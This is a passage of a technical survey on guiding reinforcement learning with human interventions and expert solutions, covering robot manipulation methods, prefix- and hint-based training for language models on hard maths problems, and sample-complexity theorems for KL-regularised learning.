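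The operator's timing also matters. Zhao and colleagues wrote rules for when to step in. The operator completes the first three to five attempts, and after that lets a badly wrong attempt run until time is up. If the same mistake happens twice in the same place, the operator intervenes earlier on the next attempt. After five failures in a row, the operator gives another full demonstration. Zhao and colleagues admit that people can't follow these rules strictly. The same person operated every method on a given task, which keeps skill constant, but that person could still have helped one method more than another.

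SiLRI also relies on consistent actions being good ones. Mo and colleagues tested this with the sandbag by having the operator move the robot to a safe area instead of towards the desired path. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. An operator who always retreats can be very consistent, in which case SiLRI would copy the retreat closely.

### When corrections come late

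A person may correct a robot late because they are distracted or are waiting to see whether it recovers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that leaves its path and heads for a tree. If the expert takes over just before the robot would crash, it learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

One experiment measured how much delayed intervention reduced reward when HG-DAgger trained a simulated humanoid, with a program acting as the expert. With equal amounts of expert data, the average reward was 4,165 when the program intervened early, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

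In LfDI, the expert rates each takeover from 1 (the agent made a minor mistake) to 4 (it was too late to prevent a crash). A network learns a cost for each action by comparing short stretches of behaviour. It is trained to assign a higher total cost to a stretch that ended in a takeover than to one that didn't, provided the second has the same or a lower rating. The policy then imitates the expert where the expert acted, and avoids high-cost actions everywhere. This lets it learn from the period before the takeover without treating every action in that period as equally bad.

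In a simulated highway game with human experts, agents trained with LfDI travelled 928 units on average, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. They crashed or left the road in 34% of drives, compared with 85%. This result took more than 2,200 interventions. At a simulated intersection, the two methods completed the task about equally often. LfDI had a lower crash rate, 40% compared with 45%, but the difference was close to the normal variation.

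LfDI uses imitation without a task reward, and Zhu and colleagues tested it only in simulation. ReF-HIL uses a related mechanism on a real robot, penalizing the last ten actions before a person takes over, but at ten actions a second this covers only one second of delay.

### Replacing most of the operator's work

HIL-SERL needs someone to watch the robot throughout training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the live corrections with fixed rules based on one recording. Their system, AutoSERL, works as follows:

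- It compares the robot's position with a section of the recording that moves forward over time. If the robot is more than 2 cm away and the nearest point lies ahead, the system moves it to within 0.5 cm of that point.
- If the robot makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system takes it back to a safe point and replays the recorded movement that makes contact.
- Once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten of these interventions, the system switches them off for good.

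Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging objects on hooks and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 50 test episodes of each task. With the same training time and 20 demonstrations, SERL succeeded 20 times at inserting a USB plug, six times at hanging a correction tape, and never on the other four tasks. HIL-SERL took two minutes less than AutoSERL on one task, the same time on two, and 15 to 35 minutes more on the three hanging tasks.

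The objects and the robot started in the same positions every time, which made one recording unusually informative. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, and AutoSERL still learned better than SERL. A person also had to label each success, so training was not fully automatic.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide when the robot needs help. The model predicts the result of the robot's current action and estimates how close that would bring the robot to finishing. It intervenes when progress has stayed too slow over several steps, rather than after a single low estimate, because a robot often has to pass through awkward positions. It then searches a store of earlier interventions for the most similar situation, finds a good state that the robot reached later in that attempt, and steers the robot towards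 it.

Deng and colleagues added this model to HIL-SERL and compared it with HIL-SERL alone on five tasks, with 20 test episodes each. They report 8.6% higher success, a relative increase from 81% to 88%. That is seven more successes in 100 episodes, which could easily be chance. They also report 57% fewer human interventions, measured as the share of training steps under human control, which fell from 34.3% to 14.6% over three training runs. The model relies on data from earlier interventions, so it saves human effort only after people have intervened for a while.

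The same group ran a larger comparison a few months later in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). It used five tasks, three of them the same as before, with 60 test episodes per task.

| Method | Average success (%) | Training steps under human control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| AutoSERL | 73.7 | 14.3 |
| UniIntervene | 83.7 | 18.8 |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7 | 0.8 |

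UniIntervene no longer succeeded more often than HIL-SERL, but it still needed far less human control. On two of the shared tasks, its human-control figures are identical to those in the first paper, so they may not be new measurements. AutoSERL did worse than in its own paper. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper closed without grasping it, and the system guided the empty gripper along the rest of the recorded path.

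UniIntervene++ learns during training which of three controllers should act: the robot's policy, a correction towards a recorded path, or a program that plans the task's movements from estimated object positions. It regularly lets the policy act alone to check how much the policy has improved. As the policy's success at moving the ring rose from 0% to 88%, its share of control grew from 36% to 91%.

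Across the five tasks, some form of help was still active for 56% of training steps, almost all of it automatic. When Lin and colleagues removed the planning program on two of the tasks, success fell to 0% on both. UniIntervene++ therefore needs very little live correction, but it depends on a program that already contains much of what an operator would know about the task.

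## How can expert solutions help language models with problems they never solve?

A person can correct a robot as it works, but a language model in training writes far too many answers for anyone to check. But many of its practice problems already have a solution written by a person or a stronger model.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. Each action adds one token, a word or part of a word. A rollout is a complete response, often thousands of tokens long, and the reward is sparse because the model receives it only at the end.

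### Why a problem with no correct answer teaches nothing

A widely used algorithm for this training is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of n answers to the same problem, and answer i with reward r_i gets the *advantage*

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n.

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, the average reward is 0.125, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has −0.125. If all eight are wrong, the average reward and every advantage are 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Some versions also divide each advantage by the spread of the rewards, but every advantage is still 0 in this case.

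If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer less than 1% of the time. Such problems are common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solved fewer than half of the problems in a standard training set, given 32 attempts at each.

More training helps only a little. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) followed 147 problems that an even smaller model had failed 64 times each. After 1,200 training steps, the model still produced no correct answers to more than 75% of them.

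### A prior learned from human writing

A language model starts exploring from a much better policy than random choice. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human text, which is behavioural cloning on a very large scale. This gives it an action prior that describes what a person would probably write next. Several of the methods below leave out the KL penalty that would keep the model close to this prior, so the prior is only a starting point.

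The prior can be good at almost every step of a solution and still miss the key one. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model continue from longer and longer openings of correct solutions to five hard problems. Its success rate stayed near zero until the opening included the key idea, then jumped.

This is like the twenty-room building with one bad room, where the agent needed about 6,900 rollouts to find the treasure. If the bad room is room 5 and someone walks the agent through the first five rooms, it needs only about 28 rollouts.

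Changing how an answer begins can also bring out solutions that the model rarely tries. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) treat the pretrained model as a prior over reasoning paths, leave it unchanged, and train only short sequences of numbers placed before the problem. Even without training, openings that described different reasoning strategies improved the chance of success within a few attempts. The improvement shrank with more attempts, which suggests that the model could already find many of these solutions but seldom did.

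### Training with the opening of a solution

Qu and colleagues' method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), uses human-written solutions to get the model past the difficult part. A *guided prefix* is the opening part of a correct solution, which the model has to continue. Like the guide policy in Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, it takes the learner to a state from which success is more likely. The method works as follows:

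1. For each hard problem, the researchers test evenly spaced prefixes and keep the shortest one that lets the untrained model succeed at least once. If none does, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. They add the prefix to the problem, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
3. The model trains on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the hard problems, and earns a reward only for a correct final answer.

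The model never trains to reproduce the prefix. All the text it learns from is its own.

Before testing POPE, Qu and colleagues tried several simpler remedies on problems that the model had failed 128 times each:

- An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. The model's choices became uncontrollably random, and it solved about as few problems as without the bonus.
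- GRPO limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. A looser limit was supposed to let the model learn more from rare successes, but it also increased randomness without solving meaningfully more problems.
- *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Training on it directly still requires a success to learn from, and it reduces the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Results got worse as k increased.
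- Easier problems could teach skills that carry over to harder ones. Adding them sped up progress at first, but the model then levelled off below where it ended up with the hard problems alone.

Qu and colleagues attribute the last result to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving whatever already earns reward and makes little progress on the rest. They also trained a model on only two problems, one hard and one easy. When the two were unrelated, the model learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone.

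The table shows results, in per cent, without guidance at test time. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions for school students. The hard problems are the ones the models trained on.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
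| 256 hard, with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

POPE's clearest effect was on the hard problems, especially when easy ones would otherwise have crowded them out. Its effect on competition scores was smaller. The paper's summary compares POPE's 58% on AIME with the base model's 48%, but the 58% came from training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. Training on the same mixture without guidance reached 57%, a difference of about half a problem out of 30. Guidance helped more on HMMT, which is harder.

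Qu and colleagues chose the hard problems because the base model had failed them every time, but it later solved them in 0.6% of attempts. So the model could solve some of these problems, but only very rarely.

### Why success with a prefix carries back

At test time, the model has to solve the problem without a prefix. In the twenty-room building, an agent that always starts in room 6 learns nothing about the first five rooms. But once it has mastered the rest, it only has to reach room 6 on its own. If it still picks the right door 80% of the time in rooms 1 to 4 and 1% of the time in room 5, it will reach room 6 about once in 244 attempts, which is far fewer than 6,900. It can then learn the early rooms from these successes.

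Qu and colleagues think that something similar happens in language models, and that the models' tendency to check and revise earlier steps helps. When a model goes back over part of the prefix, it also practises reasoning that it might reach without the prefix. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to any part of the prefix. It solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the unguided ones.

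PrefixRL, a method from Setlur and colleagues, shows that some transfer can occur without practising the unguided problem. It needs no human solutions. The researchers chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed 512 times each, and kept sampling until they had one correct answer to each. They cut each answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained the model on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 originals. As in POPE, the model is never trained to produce the prefix.

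In a separate experiment, the model trained only on the prefixed problems. Accuracy improved first at prefix lengths similar to those in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix. When all the training prefixes were very long, improvement was slower, but the model still got better at the unprefixed problems after 800 steps. This is possible because a neural network uses the same weights in every state. An agent that stored each state's action probabilities separately could not improve this way, because training would never change its behaviour in the early states.

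The model did more than copy the prefix's strategy. At the start of training, about 90% of its continuations on one problem mentioned a theorem that also appeared in many of the prefixes. That share fell during training, while a different approach, initially found in less than 2% of answers, became more common. The same changes appeared when the model answered the problem without a prefix.

In another small test, with only three problems, Setlur and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem while showing it a full solution to another that used the same high-level strategy. The model's pass@4 rose to 63% on the first problem and 60% on the second, which it had never practised solving. Ordinary training on the first problem alone reached 18% on that problem. Showing the model a solution to an unrelated problem did not produce a similar gain.

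On the 1,000 training problems, PrefixRL reached the same accuracy as the best alternative with half as much computation, including the computation used to find the correct answers. The alternative first imitated those answers and then used reinforcement learning. PrefixRL's final accuracy was 45 percentage points higher. Prefixes from a different model, Qwen3-4B, worked about as well.

Setlur and colleagues also prove that any policy that is optimal on prefixed and unprefixed problems together is also optimal on the unprefixed ones, provided the original answers are correct and a single policy could write all of them. But real training stops well short of an optimal policy, and the theorem doesn't establish how well an imperfect one will transfer.

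In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) object that POPE and PrefixRL improve success with guidance and rely on that improvement carrying over to attempts without it. In their tests, whether it carried over depended on the model's size. With models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, such methods did worse than plain GRPO.

Their own method multiplies each guided answer's advantage by

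probability of the answer without guidance / probability of the answer with guidance.

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one, correct answers get an average weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and wrong answers get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Successes that depended on the hint therefore count for little in training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method improved average accuracy on maths benchmarks by 3.9 percentage points over plain GRPO.

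But the correction also weakens learning where guidance matters most. If the model could never solve a problem alone, correct guided answers would get a weight of zero, and the model would learn only from its mistakes. The practical version reduces this effect by applying the weights token by token.

The best prefix length also changes as the model improves. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, pass@8 on the 147 problems rose from 2.2% to 85.4% as the prefixes revealed more of the solution. The paper proposes a backward curriculum that starts with long prefixes and gradually shortens them. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length for each problem during training, because a prefix that once made a problem manageable can later make it too easy. Qu and colleagues found that POPE worked with one fixed prefix per problem.

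### Training on the expert's own words

Researchers can also train the model to reproduce a whole expert solution instead of continuing a partial one. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. Their method, LUFFY, groups seven answers from the model with one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. If all seven of the model's answers are wrong, the expert answer has an advantage of 0.875 and the model learns to imitate it. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and imitation stops.

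In the simplest version, the weight on each expert token is proportional to the probability π that the model already gives it. The model therefore learns 50 times as much from a token with a probability of 0.5 as from one with 0.01, even though the unfamiliar token may contain the idea it lacks. Yan and colleagues found that the model's answers quickly became less varied. They changed the weight to

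0.1π / (π + 0.1)²,

which is 0.083 at a probability of 0.01 and 0.139 at 0.5. The familiar token now counts less than twice as much.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.1% on six maths benchmarks when trained with LUFFY, 48.2% with imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and 45.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On three tests outside maths, it averaged 57.8% with LUFFY, 57.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 44.8% with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. When Yan and colleagues trained a weaker model on difficult problems, its reward rose steadily with LUFFY but ended at zero with ordinary reinforcement learning.

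Other researchers have had less success with LUFFY. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments with Llama, PrefixRL beat LUFFY and the other comparison methods by more than 10 percentage points on held-out competition problems. Qu and colleagues couldn't get LUFFY to train stably on their hard problems with human solutions.

The source of the solutions probably explains part of this. DeepSeek-R1, like other reasoning models, writes long answers in which it tries things and checks them, while a human solution usually presents only the finished argument. When Qu and colleagues trained their model to imitate full human solutions, it scored 33.9% on AIME, compared with 48.1% before this training.

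A compromise is to have the model write correct answers in its own words with help from the expert solution, then train it to imitate those answers. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) showed a model the first 80% of the human solution to each of 4,428 competition problems. The model solved 5.85% of the problems only with this help and another 3.61% only without it. Some human solutions rely on methods the model can't follow, so the paper trains on correct answers produced both with and without the help.

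*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a model to imitate a guided answer only if it is correct and improves on the unguided ones. In a simulation, the guidance was wrong about three of the eight kinds of difficult decision. The method used an average of 7.4 guided answers per run, yet the model then solved 99.5% of the hard test problems because the same decisions recurred in many of them.

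### Hiding the answer

A model that can see a complete solution can earn the reward by copying the result. In *Hide to Guide*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) blank out the parts that reveal the answer. For example, in "the garden is 12 m by 7 m, so its area is 84 m²", they would hide the three numbers but leave the reasoning. Their method, SMEPO, hides numbers in maths solutions, program code in coding solutions, and names in records of web searches.

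The table shows average scores in per cent after training on 1,000 examples per subject, with no solution visible at test time.

| Subject | No expert solution | Full solution visible in training | Solution with blanks (SMEPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 47.6 | 41.0 | 50.3 |
| Code | 56.5 | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| Web search | 45.6 | 23.2 | 48.8 |

Models that saw full solutions during training did worse than models that saw none. Hiding random parts didn't work either, so the improvement depended on which parts the researchers hid. In one comparison, SMEPO took 2.4 hours to match the best result that plain GRPO reached in 9.9 hours.

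### Examples that fade out

Sometimes nobody has a solution to a problem, but there are solutions to similar ones. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) puts two worked examples before the problem in half of the rollouts at the start of training. This share falls steadily to zero, so the model has to solve problems without examples by the end. Most tasks required only 20 worked examples in total.

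The method beat plain GRPO in all ten cases when tested on five kinds of puzzle with two 3-billion-parameter models. Some gains were only one or two percentage points, but one model's success at sorting words rose from 53% to 76%. For Q, a programming language with little public code, success rose from 5% to 26%. Showing examples to the untrained model brought its success at Q to only 0.4%, so most of the improvement came from training.

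The choice of examples and algorithm matters. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, fading examples raised success at word sorting from 20% to 67% but lowered success at transforming grids of numbers from 9% to 2%. In the one task where the researchers varied the starting share of rollouts with examples, shares above half worked less well.

A hint can be as short as the name of a technique, such as "generating functions". In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a cheap language model suggest two techniques per problem, without checking whether either worked.

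The model practised with and without these hints, and also learned to reproduce its successful hinted answers from the problem alone. With eight attempts per problem, it averaged 48.9% on five maths benchmarks, about the same as plain GRPO with 32 attempts (48.7%). Randomly chosen hints worked better than those ranked most useful, which suggests variety mattered more than finding the best hint.

### New abilities or faster learning?

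These methods raise the number of problems a model solves, but the model might have solved them without guidance if given more attempts. Researchers often test this by comparing pass@k before and after training. If pass@1 rises but the untrained model catches up at large k, training has only made solutions the model could already find more likely.

The result depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises this to one in ten. At k = 128, the problem looks newly solvable because the untrained model has only about a 1% chance of solving it, but at k = 50,000 the untrained model would almost certainly solve it too.

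By this standard, PrefixRL cannot add anything entirely new on its training problems when the prefixes come from the model itself, because the model had already solved all of them. But some of those solutions took more than 512 attempts to find, so finding them routinely is a large practical gain. On AIME, PrefixRL's advantage grew from 18 percentage points at eight attempts to 28 at 64. If training had only made the model's usual solutions more likely, the advantage should have shrunk.

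Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, offers a more detailed test, comparing 20 published models with the versions they started from. Yang divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the gain from completing more answers before the length limit.
- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often once an answer is complete.
- *Reach* is the gain on problems that the original model completed eight times and got wrong every time, minus the trained model's losses in the reverse case.

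Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on all four sets of physics and maths problems. Among 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, Yang found five where the difference held up after further attempts or a close reading of the answers. Most of the gains came from finishing answers within the length limit when it was tight, and from solving problems more reliably when it wasn't.

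Two of the 20 models had trained with guidance. One saw part of a solution with every training problem, and the other saw hints with about four-fifths of them. These two had the highest reach on the harder of the two physics sets, but it was at most 1.8 percentage points. Both also trained on the same problems, so the choice of problems may explain their lead.

Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on hard physics problems and gave it the missing physical set-up in several ways, including hints and a teacher's full solution. The help changed what the model wrote during training, but Yang found no clear improvement over plain reinforcement learning on new problems. The experiment was small, with at most 60 updates, and could have missed a modest benefit.

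Yang defines reach strictly, excluding any problem on which the original model ran out of space even once in eight attempts. Yang also tests on new problems, while POPE's largest gains were on its training problems. Those gains show that guidance can teach a model to solve particular problems that it almost never solved before.

The evidence that this extends to new problems is mixed. PrefixRL's results on AIME and HMMT are the strongest evidence that it does, but Yang did not test PrefixRL or POPE. PrefixRL also made the model's answers shorter, so some of its gain may come from finishing more answers within the length limit.

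## How much searching can guidance save in theory?

While experiments measure how much guidance helped on particular tasks, theorems can show how the saving depends on the guidance. For example, they can show how much more searching is saved by doubling the number of demonstrations, or how much searching remains when the prior almost never proposes the right answer.

Most of these theorems concern *sample complexity*, the number of episodes an algorithm needs to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. If the best policy always finds the treasure and ε is 0.1, the learned policy has to find it at least 90% of the time. Chance can make any algorithm fail, so the guarantee only has to hold with high probability, such as 95%. An *upper bound* shows that some algorithm needs no more than a certain number of episodes. A *lower bound* shows that every algorithm needs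 at least a certain number on some task.

### What another demonstration is worth

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a familiar recipe, which is to clone the expert and then practise with a KL penalty for moving away from the clone. The task has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and the expert provides N demonstrations without rewards. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of practice episodes is at most

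H⁶S³A² / (Nε²).

Suppose this bound comes to a million episodes with 100 demonstrations and ε = 0.1. With 200 demonstrations, it falls to 500,000. With 100 demonstrations and ε = 0.05, it rises to four million, and 400 demonstrations would bring it back to a million. Bounds for learning without demonstrations also grow with 1/ε², but they depend on different powers of S, A and H, so a single demonstration does not guarantee a saving.

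The theorem assumes that the expert's average return is within ε/2 of the best possible and that the demonstrations come from the task the agent will practise. The proof has four steps:

1. The clone's action probabilities come from the posterior-average formula behind PostBC. No action has zero probability, so the expert's KL divergence from the clone is finite. Over a whole episode, it is at most about SAH/N.
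2. The expert's own policy is one of those the agent could choose. Its penalised score is its return minus α × SAH/N, where α is the weight of the penalty. If the agent gets within ε/4 of the best penalised score, its return is at most ε/4 + α × SAH/N below the expert's.
3. Setting α to Nε/(4SAH) makes the last term ε/4. Adding the expert's own shortfall of ε/2 gives a total of ε.
4. Practising with a penalty of weight α takes about H⁵S²A/(αε) episodes. Substituting the value of α gives the bound.

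More demonstrations make the clone more accurate, so the agent can use a stronger penalty without losing much reward. A stronger penalty reduces the practice the agent needs because it makes the agent less sensitive to errors in its Q-values. Without a penalty, a small error can switch the agent completely to a worse action, and the loss is proportional to the error. With a penalty, the action probabilities change gradually, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error once errors are small compared with α.

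*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the exact rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a learner that can try any action in any state. With K state–action pairs, this learner needs about KH³ / (ε × max(ε, α)) samples when ε is small enough. Earlier bounds of this kind grew with H⁵. An agent that has to reach each state by acting has a harder problem, and nobody has proved a lower bound for it that depends on α. The power of six in the demonstration bound may therefore be much too high.

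The penalty reduces the practice needed only with a good prior. In the twenty-room building, the winning policy has a divergence of 27.7 from uniform guessing and 4.46 from the expert-like prior. To keep the penalty on this policy below 0.1, α can be at most 0.0036 with the uniform prior and 0.022 with the expert-like one. The bound in step 4 is then about six times lower with the expert-like prior.

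This saving is tiny compared with the drop from 10^12 rollouts to 87, because the theorem's algorithm keeps optimistic estimates for actions it has rarely tried, like the agent that steered the boat to the chest, instead of choosing actions at random. In a task with few states, it therefore avoids the exponential waiting time even without an expert. The theorem fits the building poorly because the building's paths never rejoin, which gives it about 370 billion rooms, and the bound grows with S³.

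Sometimes the clone needs no practice. If the expert always takes the same action in each state, a clone trained on N demonstrations falls short of the expert by about SAH²/N, so SAH²/ε demonstrations are enough to reduce the gap to about ε. If the expert's choices vary, cloning only guarantees a gap of about √(SAH³/N), and practice can help much more.

### The same bound with preferences

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* extends the result to a task with no visible reward. The clone produces pairs of rollouts, people compare them, and a reward model learns from the answers. The agent then practises on the reward model's output, again with a KL penalty towards the clone. The bound on practice episodes is the same, provided that there are at least about

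- ζSA/ε comparisons, and
- H²SA/ε demonstrations.

ζ is larger when preferences can reveal less about the size of a difference in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people almost always prefer the better rollout once the difference is large, so their answers barely distinguish a large difference from a very large one. ζ is about 485 million if each of 20 steps can earn up to 1, but the corresponding number is about 5 if the whole rollout can earn at most 1, as with a typical sparse reward.

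The demonstrations also protect against reward hacking. People have judged only the clone's rollouts, so the reward model is most accurate for similar behaviour, and the penalty keeps the agent close to it. Ibarz and colleagues' agents needed continuing feedback to avoid reward hacking, whereas here people make all the comparisons before practice starts. But the theorem requires so many demonstrations that, with a perfectly consistent expert, the clone would already be good enough.

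### When the right answer has a chance of 1 in 10,000

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved a limit, for language models, on how much searching an algorithm can avoid. The algorithm can sample answers from the model and ask for the reward of any sampled answer. They count samples and reward checks separately because sampling often takes fewer resources than checking.

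Their limit depends on the *coverage coefficient*,

C = largest value of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all problems x and answers y,

where π₀ is the base model and π* is the best policy under a KL penalty towards it. While demonstrator action coverage compares a clone with the expert one action at a time, this compares the base model with the best policy over whole answers.

Suppose there is one problem, and the base model gives its only correct answer with probability 1 in 10,000. The reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. The best policy multiplies the correct answer's probability by exp(1/α) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1, which gives the following values.

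| α | Best policy's chance of the right answer | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 146 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 6,878 |
| 0.05 | 99.998% | 10,000 |

With a weak penalty, C is close to the average number of samples it takes to find the right answer by chance. The theorem shows that, on some problems, no algorithm can do much better. Unless it checks the reward of at least an eighth of all possible answers, the number of samples must be at least a constant times the smallest of

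C, exp(1/(2α)) and exp(α²d/2),

where d is the number of adjustable parameters. At α = 0.05, the second number is about 22,000, and the third is above 10,000 if d is at least 7,400. The algorithm then needs on the order of 10,000 samples. If a better base model gave the right answer 1% of the time, C would fall to about 100.

One brute-force way around the limit is to check the reward of a large share of all possible answers. This is easy for a three-digit code, since an eighth of the 1,000 possible codes is only 125. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, which is far too many to search this way.

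The other way is to try different parameters until the model is likely to produce the right answer. In the problems that Foster and colleagues constructed, this happens only when the parameters point almost exactly in a hidden direction. With 100,000 parameters and α = 0.05, the third number in the list is about 10^54. Real problems may offer more clues, so the theorem doesn't show that every hard problem requires this much searching.

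However, low coverage need not increase the number of reward checks. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that samples many answers but checks only those that differ enough from the ones it has already checked. The number of samples still grows in proportion to C, but the number of checks does not depend on C, which would be useful if a person had to do the checking.

A learner that has only existing recordings faces a similar limit. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves that the data it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to how much more often the best policy takes some action in some state than the recordings do. Ordinary pretraining may provide more coverage than its test scores suggest because, according to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), coverage improves faster than the standard measure of how well a model predicts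 text.

### Going back one step instead of starting again

Coverage of whole answers can be very poor even when coverage of each step is good. If a model picks the right door half the time, the ratio is 2 for each room but 2^20, or about a million, for the whole 20-room walk. Foster and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can return to earlier points in an answer, the number of samples it needs depends on the ratio per step. The result requires that a fairly simple policy that generates one token at a time can represent the best behaviour.

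*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) isolates the value of going back. In its example, a model slightly favours one hidden path, and after any wrong turn it chooses uniformly at random. The learner has to infer the path from what the model generates. If the path has H steps and the model makes the right choice at each with probability p, a learner that always starts at the beginning needs at least 1/(3p^(H−1)) rollouts to identify the last step reliably.

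For 20 steps with four options each and p = 0.5, that is about 175,000 rollouts. A learner that can return to any point it has already reached can sample the first choice repeatedly until the favourite is clear, then do the same for each later choice. By Rege's formula, it needs about 1,900 single-step samples to recover the whole path with the same reliability. Seeing the model's exact probabilities along each rollout doesn't remove the first learner's problem, because it still has to reach the end of the path. Rege proves that the same kind of gap can arise in training with a KL penalty and a reward for the final answer.

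This supports the use of guided prefixes and backward curricula, as do the bounds for Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning.

### Experts who make mistakes, and networks that generalise

The demonstration bound requires a nearly optimal expert. If the expert's return is 0.2 below the best possible, the proof guarantees only that the agent's return will be within a little more than 0.2 of the best, although the agent may do better.

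Random slips by the expert can greatly increase the number of recordings that pure imitation needs. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a setting where noise replaces the expert's action with probability η at each step. The learner sees no rewards and tries to match what the expert would do without the noise. If it learns from fixed recordings, the number it needs grows with 1/(1 − η)^(H+2), where H is the number of steps in the task. For η = 0.2, this factor is about 136 for a 20-step task and nearly 8 billion for a 100-step task, because recordings without a slip become extremely rare.

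If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds grows only with H², so going from 20 steps to 100 multiplies the number of rounds by 25. This result assumes the learner knows how the noise behaves. In tests on modular addition and school maths problems, Sriraman and colleagues found that learning this way clearly beat cloning when the teacher was noisy. Neither analysis includes a reward, which could also help expose the mistakes.

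The theorems apply even less to neural networks. The main demonstration bound counts every state separately, which is impractical with camera images. A second version replaces the number of states with the number of features, d, giving H⁶d³/(Nε²). It assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, but a neural network has to learn its features. Foster and colleagues also rely on linear features in their algorithms, and they call extending the algorithms to more general models perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

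### When the experts were solving different tasks

Demonstrations may also come from tasks that differ in ways the learner can't see. For example, a teacher may know how each student learns best, while the recordings show only grades and lessons. A policy cloned from these recordings would mix lessons that suit different students.

In *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) treat such recordings as evidence about which tasks are likely. Their method, ExPerior, builds a prior over tasks instead of a prior over actions. If several priors fit the recordings, one version picks the least informative. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a task at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that were the real one. It then updates its beliefs using the rewards it receives.

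They measure success by *regret*, the total reward lost over T episodes compared with knowing the best policy from the start. Their theorem covers a simpler relative of ExPerior, in which each episode is a single choice among K options and the experts always choose the best option for their own task. If p(a) is the share of experts who chose option a, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most a constant times

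√(T log(KT/δ)) × Σ [√(p(a)p(b)) / (p(a) + p(b))] × [√p(a) + √p(b)],

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different options a and b.

If all the experts chose the same option, every term is zero, and so is the regret. With two options, a 90–10 split gives a bound about half as large as an even split, and a 99–1 split gives one about 15% as large. If the experts spread their choices evenly over all K options, the bound becomes about K√(KT log T), which is K times as large as the standard bound for the same kind of algorithm without experts. The theorem therefore guarantees a benefit only when the experts agree enough.

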